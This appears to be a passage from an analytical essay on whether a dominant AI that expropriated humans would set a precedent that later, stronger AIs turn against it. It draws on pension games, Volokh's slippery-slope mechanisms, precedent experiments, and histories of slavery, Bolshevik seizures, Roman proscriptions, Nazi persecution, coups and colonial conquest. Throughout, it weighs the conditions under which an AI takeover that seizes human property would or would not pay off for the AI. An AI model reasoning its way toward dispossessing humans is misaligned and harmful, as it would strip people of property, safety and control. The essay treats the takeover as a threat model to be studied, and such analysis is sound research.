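The pension game illustrates why. If every worker is to give a full unit of food from the start, the first worker does better by giving nothing and letting the next generation begin, which yields 3 instead of 2. Suppose instead that support starts at 0.6 units and then rises to 0.87, 0.96 and so on, approaching 1. The first worker gives 0.6 and receives 0.87, which is worth about 2.6, for a net gain of 2. Waiting would bring only 0.6 from the next generation, worth 1.8. Every later worker also gains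 2, whether they continue the sequence or restart it.

If AIs followed such a sequence and counted humans as the first predecessors, A would have reason to spare them. But humans would get the least protection, because they came first. A might leave them only 60% of what it would under a fully established rule, while later AIs would get nearly all of what that rule would give them. The sequence could just as well begin with D sparing A.

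Starting again is also more tempting if it's cheap. *Endogenous transfer institutions in overlapping generations* concludes that, in an economy that doesn't change over time, support between generations can make everyone better off only if the institution that provides it costs as much to build as it transfers. Otherwise the young could build a new one for less than it costs to support the old. Similarly, A could store copies of every old AI model at almost no cost and offer this as proof that it respects its predecessors. If D accepted that, A wouldn't need to spare the humans.

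D might ignore proof of any kind and consider only whether A was useful or dangerous. A had ruled the world and might try to regain power, as deposed rulers do in the killing game, whereas the humans had been too weak to threaten A. D could therefore believe that A had treated the humans well and still consider it too risky to let A live.

Ignoring the past can still be a mistake for D if E will judge D by how it treated A. But E will do that only if it expects its own successor to judge it the same way, so AIs ignoring the past can be as self-sustaining as AIs respecting it. If A thinks 95% of its possible successors would decide its fate without regard to how it treated humans, Δ can be at most 0.05, and with the original numbers A would take the humans' property.

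## Whether a precedent carries over to unlike cases

Suppose A has robbed the humans and is now at D's mercy. D can treat the robbery as a precedent only if D thinks A is in the position the humans were in. Courts often decide questions like this. In English and American law, a court normally has to follow a higher court's earlier ruling if the new case matches the old one in the respects that decided it. If the cases differ in a way that matters, the court can *distinguish* the earlier ruling, which means leaving it in force but not applying it.

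In *The Mechanisms of the Slippery Slope* (2003), the law professor Eugene Volokh explains that a ruling supports a later one when the reason for the first also covers the new case. He imagines a court that allows a ban on racist and other bigoted insults. That ruling would support a ban on swearing if the court's reason were that insults add little to political debate, but not if its reason were that bigoted insults in particular add little.

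A could have many reasons for taking what the humans owned, and some of them would later cover A as well:

| Reason for taking from the humans | Does it cover A? |
|---|---|
| They weren't AIs | No |
| They might have built a rival AI | Only if A might too |
| They did no useful work | Yes, once D does everything better |
| A newer mind could make better use of their property | Yes, if D could |
| They couldn't prevent it | Yes |

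If D wanted to spare A, it could easily argue that the humans' case was different. The humans needed farmland, clean air and mild temperatures, whereas an old AI can run on a few chips or wait in storage. A is also software like D, and other AIs may have contracts with it. If D wanted to rob A, it could argue that A and the humans were both able to keep agreements, that newer minds had overtaken both, and that neither could resist. A judge who reasoned this freely would risk being reversed by a higher court. D has no court above it, so it need only worry about how others, such as E, will interpret its reasons.

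A court might try to stop later judges from extending its ruling by saying that its reasons apply only to humans. Volokh doubts that such statements restrain later judges much, because those judges may accept an exception and reject its limits. In 1979 the US Supreme Court let the police record, without a warrant, the numbers a person dialled. One of its reasons was that callers know the phone company keeps such records. When Congress debated tracking people's internet use in 2001, both sides treated the ruling as sound, but that reason, which didn't fit the internet, was no longer discussed.

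If A gives no reasons, D can supply its own. *The Camel's Nose Is in the Tent*, another legal study of slippery slopes, points out that actions in law and ethics usually need a justification, so one action leads to another mainly through the arguments for it. James Madison relied on this when he opposed a tax to support Christian ministers. He argued that a government able to favour Christianity over other religions could just as easily favour one Christian sect over the rest. The step from "AIs only" to "our family of AIs only" is very similar. Volokh replies that Madison's fear was justified only if people would read the tax as endorsing a broad power over religion, rather than only a modest tax shared evenly among Christians.

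### How one step makes the next more likely

Volokh calls something a slippery slope whenever one decision makes it materially more likely that *other people* will later make a decision one opposes. It doesn't matter that someone could distinguish the two decisions if the people in charge wouldn't. He thinks slopes would be rare among fully informed people with settled, simple preferences, since they would still oppose after the first step whatever they opposed before it. AIs may come closer to this than voters do, but some of his mechanisms work without ignorance or confusion.

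In one of them, the first step makes the next one cheaper. In a hypothetical city, 20% of voters oppose street cameras, 20% want cameras without face recognition, and 60% want cameras with it. Three in ten of those who want cameras think they cost too much. A proposal for cameras with face recognition therefore gets 42% of the vote and fails, while one for cameras alone gets 56% and passes. Once the city has paid for the cameras, cost is no longer an objection, and face recognition passes with 60%. By voting for the cameras, people who wanted them without face recognition helped bring about the outcome they least wanted.

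Robbing the humans could leave A with similar equipment, such as a register of who owns what and machines for taking over power stations, along with practice in using them. Machines for clearing farmland would not threaten C, but control of the power stations would, because C's data centre needs electricity. D could also end up with the equipment.

The first step can also shift power. Suppose half of all voters own guns and oppose a handgun ban by 80% to 20%, while the other half support it by 75% to 25%. The ban fails, with 52.5% against. If a costly training requirement gradually cuts gun owners to 40% of voters, 53% will favour the ban, though neither group has changed its views. The equivalent among AIs would be A keeping all the humans' factories and becoming stronger than B and C together.

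Neither mechanism requires anyone to think that humans and AIs are alike, so either could endanger C even if A sincerely regarded humans as a different kind of thing. But C could again protect itself by demanding a share of what A took, without protecting the humans.

Winning can also make a party *look* stronger. Legislators often don't know how much support a movement has, so they may take one victory as a sign of its strength and stop opposing it. If B and C do nothing while A robs the humans, A may conclude that B and C won't resist the next robbery either, and B and C may each conclude the same about the other.

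In Volokh's best-known kind of slippery slope, a decision changes people's attitudes. Somebody who knows nothing about the drug peyote might reasonably infer from the ban on it that it's dangerous. He expects this effect to be strongest when people have no firm opinion, find the subject complicated and trust whoever made the decision. C presumably has firm opinions about its own survival, so it wouldn't infer from the robbery that robbing the weak is right. A newly built AI might infer this if it learned about the world from records in which humans had no rights. But AIs would have rights in those records, so the new AI might take it for granted that AIs have rights and humans don't, which could make the AI-only rule more durable.

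People also tend to like whatever looks like a compromise. In an experiment Volokh cites, people who compared a basic camera with a mid-range one were evenly divided over which was the better deal. When the choice included an expensive model, people preferred the mid-range camera to the basic one by more than two and a half to one. With humans already excluded, a rule protecting only *useful* AIs might come to look like a compromise between protecting all AIs and protecting only the strongest.

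A halfway rule can be unstable for the opposite reason, which is that some people think it is worse than either extreme. Suppose four judges on a court of nine would allow a ban on all insults, and two would allow a ban on bigoted insults only. The other three would prefer to protect all insults, but think singling out bigoted ones is the worst option. A ban on all insults fails with four votes, but a ban on bigoted insults passes with six. Once that ban is in place, the three who dislike the distinction join the four, and the ban extends to all insults by seven votes to two. AIs could move from the AI-only rule to a narrower one in the same way if enough of them cared more about consistency than about protecting the weak. But any AI that would lose its protection would have to vote against its own safety, so the votes would have to come from AIs that felt secure.

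Volokh adds that people are more willing to take a first step when they have a firm guarantee against the last one. For example, gun owners might accept registration if a constitutional right ruled out confiscation. Similarly, firm legal protection for old AIs would give them less reason to spare humans.

### When a group's first outcome lasts

Laboratory experiments can show how similar two situations must be for a precedent to carry over, because researchers control how much the situations differ. In the simplest case, nothing changes. In *Strategic Uncertainty, Equilibrium Selection, and Coordination Failure in Average Opinion Games* (1991), John van Huyck, Raymond Battalio and Richard Beil had players in groups repeatedly choose a whole number from 1 to 7. Players earned more the closer their choice was to the group's median, so a group could settle on any of the seven numbers. Duffy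 and Fehr report in *Equilibrium selection in similar repeated games* (2017) that the median in later rounds was the same as in the first.

Newcomers can inherit such a pattern. Camerer and Knez (2000), in *Increasing Cooperation in Prisoner's Dilemmas by Establishing a Precedent of Efficiency*, used a "weak-link" game, in which players also choose numbers from 1 to 7. Everyone earns more when the lowest number chosen is higher, but a player who chooses a number above the lowest earns less than one who matches it. If one player chooses 5 and the other 3, they get 70 and 90 cents. Everyone does best if all choose 7, but a single cautious player can reduce everyone's earnings. Only one of seven groups of three settled on 7. The researchers then had four pairs play first, and all four settled on 7. A third player who knew what the pair had done then joined each pair, and all four trios chose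 7 in every round.

Like the newcomers in the experiment, D would arrive knowing the history. But the newcomers joined people who were already doing as well as possible, so they could only lose by choosing a different number. D, by contrast, might gain a great deal by breaking with the pattern.

### When the game changes

Camerer and Knez's main experiment tested whether a good history carries over to a game in which people are tempted to cheat. Pairs of students played five rounds of the weak-link game, and nearly all settled on 7. The same pairs then played five rounds of a prisoner's dilemma, again choosing numbers from 1 to 7. Each player got $2.10 if both chose 7 and $1.50 if both chose 1. If one chose 1 and the other chose 7, the player who chose 1 got $2.70 and the other got $0.90.

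In the first round of the new game, 71% of these players chose 7, compared with 15–30% of players without that history. They also expected their partners to choose high numbers, so they weren't just repeating a habit.

However, the effect depended heavily on the labels, and the precedent lost most of its effect when they changed, even though the incentives were as similar as before. In another version, the prisoner's dilemma offered only three choices, numbered 1 to 3, with the same payoffs as 1, 4 and 7 before, so the most cooperative choice was now 3 instead of 7. After the weak-link game, 50% of players chose it, compared with 29% and 42% in the two rounds of play without that history, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

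Other researchers found that good precedents carry over between games that offer little temptation to cheat. Devetag (2005), in *Precedent Transfer in Coordination Games*, had groups begin with a game in which the best outcome was easier to reach. Most then also reached the best outcome in a game like the weak-link game, where larger groups usually fail. Duffy and Fehr also describe a 2000 experiment by Frederick Rankin, van Huyck and Battalio, who gave people a series of similar games and changed both the payoffs and the labels each time. The players couldn't just repeat an earlier choice, and they most often followed the principle of choosing the option that was best if everyone chose it. Precedents can therefore survive relabelling if people have seen enough varied cases to pick out what the cases have in common, but D would have only one case of a dominant AI dealing with humans.

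Duffy and Fehr's own results are much less favourable to precedent. They put 140 students into 14 groups of ten and paired them at random within their group in each round. Each player chose X or Y. Two players who chose X got 20 each, and two who chose Y got 10 each. If they differed, the one who chose X got nothing and the other got a "temptation" payoff. When this payoff was 10 or 15, nobody could gain by choosing Y against a partner who chose X, although X was still risky. When it was 25 or 30, a player could gain by doing so. The temptation payoff changed after about 30 rounds, and changed back after about 30 more.

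| Temptation payoff in each stage | X in stage 1 | X in stage 2 | X in stage 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30, then 10, then 30 | 11% | 99% | 9% |
| 10, then 30, then 10 | 99% | 7% | 100% |
| 25, then 15, then 25 | 10% | 63% | 12% |
| 15, then 25, then 15 | 68% | 5% | 67% |

Players' choices depended on the payoffs and hardly at all on past play. Steady cooperation was possible in theory even when cheating was profitable, because nobody knew which round would be the last and players could punish cheating by refusing to cooperate later. Yet no group carried cooperation over. Players who had just cooperated 99% of the time throughout a stage did no better than beginners. Only 40% of them chose X in the first round after the payoff rose to 30, compared with 60% of those who started the experiment at 30.

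Two of the 14 groups did carry mistrust over from one game to the next. One cooperated only 4% of the time when the temptation payoff was 25 and 9% when it fell to 15, while the three other groups in the same position reached 78% or more at 15. The other group started badly at 15 and never recovered. Both groups played the more similar pair of games, which fits the idea that similarity helps a precedent spread. But eight of the 14 groups played that pair, so two groups chosen at random would both be among those eight about 31% of the time.

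Precedent mattered much more to Camerer and Knez's players partly because they kept the same partner throughout, whereas Duffy and Fehr's players met a different member of their group each time. Duffy and Fehr also showed the two games in different colours, so nobody could overlook the change. B and C, who have dealt with each other for years, are more like Camerer and Knez's pairs. D is a stranger to A and would easily notice that robbing an AI is different from robbing humans.

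These results bear on whether B and C would still defend each other after abandoning the humans. Suppose they faced a prisoner's dilemma, in which they could have stopped A together but each preferred to leave the fighting to the other, and neither fought. If A might now attack either of them, each has much more to gain from fighting alongside the other, as in the games where cheating a cooperative partner earned less than cooperating. Duffy and Fehr's groups went from 11% cooperation to 99% after a change of this kind, so a failure to protect humans needn't ruin the AIs' own alliance. The danger is greater if fighting together is only slightly better than staying out. In the closest comparison, where the temptation payoff fell from 25 to 15, one group in four still didn't cooperate.

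### Stretching a category

In the games, players could see exactly how the payoffs had changed. When people argue about precedent, they more often disagree about what kind of case they're dealing with. Corner, Hahn and Oaksford (2011), in *The psychological mechanism of the slippery slope argument*, proposed that slippery slopes work by moving the boundaries of categories. If a country legalises cannabis, for example, people's idea of a legal drug widens, and cocaine may then seem closer to fitting it. In three experiments, the more similar the beginning and end of a slope were, the more likely people were to put them in the same category.

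Anderson et al. (2025) note in *And the next thing you know* that there is still little research of this kind, and that people also judge a slippery slope argument by how probable they find each step. So the argument could seem weak even when two cases are very similar, if nobody could describe a likely route from one to the other.

The relevant category is "those whom one may rob". If it contains only cattle and other animals, an old AI is nothing like its members. Adding humans would stretch it a long way towards old AIs, which are much more like humans than cows when it comes to owning property, making promises and understanding threats. On Corner and colleagues' account, excluding humans from protection should therefore bring old AIs closer to exclusion than the treatment of animals does. Whether it brings them close enough depends on which features the other AIs notice. If they sort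 minds by what they're made of, old AIs remain far from the boundary.

A precedent could spread to unlike cases through intermediate ones. Duffy and Fehr describe a model by the economists Jakub Steiner and Colin Stewart in which players learn from similar past games, and one way of playing spreads step by step to games that would otherwise have had different outcomes. AIs that had excluded humans from protection might next have to decide about people with brain implants, then uploads, and then old AIs that ran no better than uploads. Each step would be small, although the first and last cases had little in common.

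### How alike humans and old AIs would have to seem

With the original numbers in the last section, A has a selfish reason to spare humans if doing so raises its chance of surviving a stronger successor by more than ten percentage points. The experiments give a rough idea of whether a precedent could have an effect that large. In Camerer and Knez's pairs, a good history raised cooperation by 41 to 56 points when the choices kept their labels, and by 8 to 21 points when they didn't. In Duffy and Fehr's groups, where the change in payoffs was obvious, a good history didn't raise cooperation.

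Suppose the precedent would raise A's chance of survival by 50 percentage points if D saw humans and old AIs as the same kind of case, and would have no effect otherwise. A should then spare the humans if it thinks there's more than a 20% chance that D will see them that way. If the precedent would add only 15 points, A should spare them only if it thinks there's more than a 67% chance that D will.

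A broad likeness between humans and old AIs, such as both having once been the most capable minds on Earth, probably wouldn't be enough for the precedent to carry over. D would have to describe both in the same terms, for example as "owners whom newer minds have overtaken", and face similar gains and risks in robbing either. These could easily differ, since an old AI might own far more than the humans did, have allies, or be able to sabotage its own data centres. If the gains clearly outweigh the risks, or the reverse, D may decide on that basis whatever A did to the humans. The precedent matters most when D's other reasons for and against robbing A are nearly balanced.

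All these experiments studied people, and most of the players in the games were students playing for a few dollars. AIs may group cases differently, because of how their developers trained them or because they can compare far more features at once. They might also be better than students at ignoring a change of label, which would help a precedent spread, and at noticing a change in payoffs, which would stop it. In the laboratory, the researchers chose the labels, but D would choose its own. It could call A an "owner" or "obsolete equipment" depending on what it wanted to do.

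## What past exclusions led to

Powerful people have often chosen labels that exposed others to mistreatment and protected themselves. Abraham Lincoln doubted that such labels gave the people who chose them much protection. In a private note from about 1854, he imagined a white man who claims the right to enslave a Black man because his own skin is lighter. Lincoln pointed out that this rule would make the white man a slave to the first person he met with lighter skin. If the man based his claim on intelligence instead, he would be a slave to the first person he met who was cleverer.

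Lincoln's note was an attack on the logic of slavery, but read as a forecast, it was wrong about white Americans. Slavery lasted more than two centuries in what is now the United States, and by 1860 slaveholders held nearly four million people. They didn't extend slavery to darker or less intelligent whites. Property among white people was secure enough for banks to accept enslaved people as collateral for loans. In the 1850s the Virginian writer George Fitzhugh argued that slavery would suit white workers too, but no state adopted the idea. Skin colour varies by small degrees, but law and custom had turned it into two categories, so people classed as white didn't have to fear enslavement for being slightly darker than a neighbour.

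Free Black people, who numbered almost half a million by 1860, were much less safe. North Carolina took the vote from free Black men in 1835 and Pennsylvania did so in 1838, while many states were dropping property requirements for white voters. A federal law of 1850 denied suspected runaways a jury and the right to testify. It paid the official who heard the case $10 for sending the person into slavery and $5 for releasing them. In 1857 the Supreme Court ruled that Black Americans couldn't be citizens even if free, and in 1859 Arkansas ordered its free Black residents to leave or face enslavement.

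So the exclusion spread to people who resembled its first victims, while white men gained rights. Racism explains part of this without precedent playing a role, since whites had restricted free Black people from the start. But slavery also gave slaveholders a reason to restrict them further, because they feared that free Black people would help enslaved people escape. Uploads might be in a similar position among AIs, because they would have human origins and might sympathise with humans.

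The slaveholders did eventually suffer for slavery. The Civil War killed roughly 700,000 people and ended slavery in the United States, almost everywhere without compensation for slaveholders. Nearly 200,000 Black men fought for the Union. In Haiti the enslaved won their own war, and in 1804, as Assadi notes, their leader Jean-Jacques Dessalines ordered the killing of the French who remained. But in both countries much of the harm to slaveholders came from victims who could fight, and the humans in the opening example can't.

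### Russia after 1917

Assadi's main evidence that expropriation ruins an economy is War Communism, the Bolsheviks' policy of seizing industry and crops between 1918 and 1921. Two studies by economic historians can be used to check the figures he gave on AXRP. *Great War, Civil War, and Recovery* (Markevich and Harrison 2011) reconstructs Russia's national income for each year from 1913 to 1928. *Russia's Home Front, 1914-1922* (Harrison and Markevich 2012) describes the events behind those income figures.

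| | Assadi | Harrison and Markevich's two studies |
|---|---|---|
| Industrial output | Down 80% | Settled at about 25% of its pre-war level |
| Urban wages | Down about two-thirds | Money wages down 96%, partly replaced by goods |
| Farming | Grain harvest down 40% | Farm output per head down by more than half |
| Income per head | No figure | Down by more than three-fifths |

His figures are therefore about right, but the seizures didn't cause all the damage. Income per head had already fallen by a fifth by 1917, about a third of the total decline. After that, Russia lost Ukraine and its grain for a time, prices rose by more than 20% a month, and bad weather helped ruin the harvest of 1921.

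Even so, Markevich and Harrison conclude that confiscation and rule by decree did more harm than the fighting. Income per head halved between 1917 and 1919, and half of the decline in large-scale industry came in 1918, before the fiercest battles. Peasants sowed a fifth less land in provinces with fighting, but also 12% less in provinces without any.

The seizures spread quickly. The Bolsheviks began with the estates of the aristocracy and the property of the church. In January 1918 they nationalised the banks, and in June large-scale industry. That summer they began taking grain by force. At first they accused only richer peasants of hoarding, but later they made whole villages and regions responsible for filling quotas. By November 1920 public ownership extended to workshops with one or two workers.

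The peasants' experience is the most useful part of this history for the precedent argument. They had taken over much of the aristocrats' land, and Harrison and Markevich report that this won the Bolsheviks some loyalty. A few months later, the Bolsheviks began taking the peasants' grain. The peasants had helped to rob the aristocrats and were among the next victims. Assadi warns the weaker AIs that they would be too.

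But the farmers cut their sowing once the state was taking their own crops and there was little in the shops to buy. They don't seem to have done so because they had watched the aristocrats lose everything. Assadi's argument requires AIs to become afraid earlier, when they have only seen it happen to others.

It's also doubtful that one seizure set a precedent for the next. The Bolsheviks had wanted to abolish private property all along, and their 1919 programme promised to prepare the way for abolishing money. Some steps did lead to others, but for practical reasons. The banks held much less usable wealth than expected, so the Bolsheviks could pay for food and the war only by printing money and taking more property.

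The Bolsheviks won the civil war and kept power, but they ruled a country with less than half its former income, where some 13 million people had died early because of war, famine and disease since 1914. Markevich and Harrison compare this with the American Confederacy, where production fell by half, though the Confederates, unlike the Bolsheviks, lost their war. In March 1921 the Bolsheviks began to allow private trade and small private industry again, and income per head didn't clearly pass its 1913 level until 1934.

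### Sulla's lists

In 82 BC the Roman general Sulla won a civil war and posted lists of enemies whom anyone could kill for a reward. These *proscriptions* also let the state seize the victims' property and barred their sons from public office. Sulla's supporters soon had people added to the lists because they wanted the victims' land. The biographer Plutarch writes that Quintus Aurelius, who had kept out of politics, found his name on a list and said his country estate was to blame.

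Sulla suffered no consequences for this. He gave up power voluntarily and died of natural causes in 78 BC. But other Romans remembered his method. In 49 BC Cicero complained in a letter that Pompey, who led one side in a new civil war, kept asking why he couldn't do what Sulla had done. Julius Caesar, who led the other side, promised not to imitate Sulla and pardoned many of his opponents.

Some of the men Caesar had pardoned murdered him in 44 BC. The next year Mark Antony, Octavian and Lepidus, who ruled together as triumvirs, issued their own lists of men to be killed. According to the historian Appian, they condemned about 300 senators and 2,000 other wealthy men, and said Caesar's murder showed that mercy was too dangerous. They also needed money to pay their armies. Lepidus lost his power to Octavian in 36 BC, and Antony killed himself in 30 BC after Octavian defeated him.

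The triumvirs clearly reused Sulla's precedent, but they did so 39 years later and in much the same situation, as victors with rich enemies and unpaid soldiers. Their victims were also men of their own class who might come back for revenge, like the defeated rivals in Egorov and Sonin's killing game. Romans had enslaved foreigners for centuries without concluding that they could put senators on a list to be killed.

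### Whom the Nazis came for

Assadi also cites Martin Niemöller, the Lutheran pastor who wrote the lines that begin "First they came". Niemöller had supported Hitler and didn't object to discrimination against Jews. He turned against the regime when it began to target Christians of Jewish ancestry, some of them members of his own congregation. The regime imprisoned him from 1937 to 1945. Assadi concludes that people who want to be safe should avoid violating the rights of others.

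Nazi persecution widened. In 1933 the regime arrested Communists, broke up the trade unions and dismissed Jewish civil servants. In 1934 it murdered leaders of its own Brownshirts, and in 1935 it deprived Jews of citizenship. It began killing disabled patients in 1939 and then murdered Jews and Roma across Europe. Killing the patients made the later murders easier in at least one respect, which is Volokh's point about equipment, because it left the regime with trained staff and a method. Men who had gassed disabled patients went on to run the death camps at Belzec, Sobibor and Treblinka.

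Much of the sequence, however, followed from what the Nazis had wanted from the beginning. Their 1920 party programme said that no Jew could be a citizen. A German who had no Jewish ancestors, wasn't disabled and didn't oppose the regime had much less to fear than Niemöller's lines suggest. Many such Germans kept their own property and cheaply bought businesses and furniture that had belonged to Jews.

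The killing of disabled patients made other Germans afraid for themselves. In August 1941 Clemens von Galen, the Catholic bishop of Münster, preached against it. He warned that if the state could kill people for being unproductive, everybody would be in danger once they grew old and weak, and so would soldiers who came home disabled. Hitler suspended the gassing of patients later that month. Historians disagree about how much the sermon influenced his decision, and doctors and nurses went on killing patients with drugs and starvation. Galen never made a similar public protest on behalf of Jews.

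His sermon closely resembles Assadi's warning to AIs that would let the useful rob the useless. People could imagine becoming unproductive, but those without Jewish ancestors couldn't imagine acquiring them. If AIs reason the same way, they will resist a rule that protects only useful agents much more strongly than one that protects only AIs.

### Whether one coup leads to another

Single cases can't show how often a precedent spreads, but coups are common enough to study statistically. In *Poverty, the Coup Trap, and the Seizure of Executive Power*, Londregan and Poole (1990) studied 121 countries from 1950 to 1982. They found that one coup made further coups more likely, even after accounting for poverty, which also makes coups more likely. They found little sign that coups slowed income growth, so in this respect coups differed from the Bolshevik seizures.

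Collier and Hoeffler (2005), in *Coup Traps*, suggest a reason that resembles the precedent argument. A sense that seizing power would be illegitimate usually holds an army back. But a government that has just taken power by force has to claim that force was acceptable, and the next group of officers can make the same claim.

They tested this with African data on 82 successful coups, 109 failed attempts and 145 plots that went no further. With everything else at its average, a country had a 10.4% chance of a plot in any year. Doubling the time since the last plot cut the risk by 62.7%, to about 4%. Some of the plots may have been invented, because governments sometimes falsely accuse their enemies of plotting, but the time since the last event predicted actual coups too. The pattern also suggests that a precedent fades if nobody repeats it.

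*Can We Predict Which Countries Are Most at Risk of a Coup?*, an LSE student project with data on 150 countries from 1980 to 2024, gives a more recent estimate. It associates a coup in the past five years with a rise of about ten percentage points in predicted risk. If robbing humans endangered A as much as a coup endangers the next ruler, that rise would be just about enough to make A hesitate, using the original numbers in the condition for sparing humans.

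A coup may not endanger the next ruler much, because some countries could have lasting weaknesses that cause all their coups. Gassebner, Gutmann and Voigt (2016), in *When to Expect a Coup D'État?*, ran more than three million statistical models on 164 countries to see which of 66 suggested causes held up. Past coups held up when the models allowed only for differences between regions, but the evidence weakened when they allowed for permanent differences between countries. Having had any coup before then no longer passed the test, though the time since the last one still seemed to matter. They stress that their results show correlation, not causation. They also cite earlier work finding that coups don't spread from one country to its neighbours, although strikes and protests do. Countries with secure property rights had fewer coups.

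Coups are good evidence that people who take power by force make it easier for others to take it from them. A would face this danger from B or D after overthrowing another AI. But the victims of coups are rulers, and officers who see a president take land from a powerless minority don't learn from it that they can overthrow him.

### Conquered peoples

Conquest is closer to what A is considering, because the victims are outsiders. The online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It* points out that until fairly recently people didn't respect the property of humans from other cultures, even though they had property law at home.

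The removal of the Cherokee is an example. President Thomas Jefferson wanted Native Americans to take up modern farming, so that they would need less land and the United States could acquire the rest. The Cherokee did so, and also adopted a written constitution modelled on the American one. In 1832 the Supreme Court ruled that the state of Georgia had no authority over their territory, but Georgia still gave their land to white settlers by lottery. In 1838 the army forced the Cherokee west to what is now Oklahoma, and perhaps 4,000 of about 16,000 died. The government also removed the Choctaw, Creek, Chickasaw and most of the Seminole. White citizens' title to their own farms remained as secure as before.

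Assadi replies that the policy was a mistake even for the United States. He blames it on President Andrew Jackson's racism and on the government's failure to keep settlers out of Cherokee land. He argues that tribes further west learned not to trust American promises, which made the later wars longer and more expensive. That is plausible, and the Seminole fought removal for seven years, in a war that killed about 1,500 American soldiers. But the United States went on making treaties with tribes until 1871, so many of them were still willing to negotiate or felt they had no choice. It had also broken promises before Jackson, so it is hard to say how much distrust he added. And because the distrust came from other Native Americans, A's robbery of humans would have the same effect only if the AIs saw themselves as the next tribe to be robbed and not as the settlers.

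Jefferson's policy wasn't very reassuring either. Assadi told Filan that the Cherokee might have needed only a tenth of their land, and that Jefferson had in mind a partly forced sale of the rest. Assadi thinks this would have been economically rational, though he doesn't say it would have been just. By the same standard, AIs that cared about their reputation might still make humans sell most of their property.

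Assadi considers Tasmania the most plausible case in which taking everything benefited the takers. Rising seas had cut the island off from Australia about 12,000 years ago, and its small population had lost many skills. British settlers arrived in the early nineteenth century and took the land. In the war that followed, they killed many Tasmanians and lost about 200 of their own. Officials moved most of the survivors to Flinders Island, where the majority died, although some Tasmanians elsewhere have descendants today. Assadi says nobody could have negotiated with the Tasmanians because they had no central authority. But the colonial government sent George Augustus Robinson to them in 1830, and he persuaded most of the survivors to leave, so bargaining was possible even between such unequal sides. The settlers' property remained safe, and nothing suggests that the settlers began to fear one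 another.

Other conquerors left local owners in place. Some Indian royal families kept their lands throughout British rule, and the rulers of Hyderabad lost theirs only in 1948, to independent India. In Mexico, the Aztec royal family joined the Spanish nobility, and the city of Tlaxcala kept some of its land. Assadi also tells how the Mongols planned to kill the people of conquered China and turn their fields into pasture, until the adviser Yelü Chucai persuaded them to tax the people instead.

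In each case the owners were useful to the conquerors. The princes and nobles helped to govern, and the Chinese farmers paid taxes. Humans living on rents in an economy run by AIs would not be useful in either way.

India also provides the best example of conquerors who frightened other owners and had to stop. From 1848 the East India Company, governing for Britain, annexed several states whose rulers had died without a natural heir. It refused to recognise adopted sons, so any prince without a son of his own could see that his family might be next. The Rani of Jhansi, who lost her state this way, became a leader of the rebellion of 1857. After suppressing the rebellion, the British government promised to respect the princes' rights and let them adopt heirs. Many other grievances had contributed to the rebellion, and several important princes had sided with the British. Britain needed to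 keep such allies, so it changed its policy.

### Did a shared legal system help?

On AXRP, Assadi gave two reasons why humans needn't expect the Tasmanians' fate. AIs won't start out so far ahead, and they will already have lived under the same property law as humans. Filan pointed out that the gap will presumably become that large at some point. Assadi agreed that he expects the shared system to have lasted for ages by then, so his case relies heavily on that system.

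| Owners | Same legal system beforehand? | What happened to their property |
|---|---|---|
| Russian landowners and industrialists | Yes | They lost nearly all of it |
| Romans on the lists | Yes | They lost it, often with their lives |
| German Jews | Yes | They lost nearly all of it |
| Cherokee | Partly, through treaties and courts | They lost their homeland and received land further west |
| Tasmanians | No | They lost all of it |
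| Indian princes | No | Many kept theirs |
| Mexican nobles | No | Some kept theirs |

Judging by these cases, a shared legal system is neither necessary nor sufficient. It can even help the robbers. In April 1938 the German government ordered Jews to register any wealth above 5,000 Reichsmarks, so officials knew what they could take. They could exclude one group from the property system and keep it running for everyone else, as the humans could in Yudkowsky and Soares's mouse city.

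Assadi could answer that his argument only needs a shared system to raise the economic cost of robbery. Russia's experience supports him, since the Bolsheviks seized property from nearly every kind of owner and output collapsed. But Germany's economy didn't collapse after the seizures of 1938, when most owners could tell from their ancestry that they weren't the target. The comparison is rough, because Germany was also rearming and Russia was in a civil war. It still suggests that the cost depends less on whether victims and robbers had shared a legal system than on whether the remaining owners could distinguish themselves from the victims.

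This evidence comes from a few well-known cases, many of which Assadi chose to support an argument. A fair test would list every group that lost the protection of the law and count how often other groups then lost it too. The list would include many exclusions that lasted for centuries without spreading, such as those of serfs and foreigners, so spreading would probably look rarer than it does in the well-known cases.

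Hatred or ideology also drove several of these exclusions, but Assadi doesn't expect either to be the main danger from AIs. An AI that had no use for humans might stop once taking more no longer benefited it, which would make a rule protecting only AIs more stable than the Nazis' rules were.

The people on both sides were also far more alike than humans and advanced AIs may be. They could have children together, learn one another's skills and change religion, so there were always people near the line whom the next law could cover. There might be nobody near the line between humans and AIs. But none of these rulers expected a more capable kind of being to replace them within a few years. The closest most people come to that is growing old. Galen appealed to old age when he defended patients, but those patients also had relatives all over Germany.
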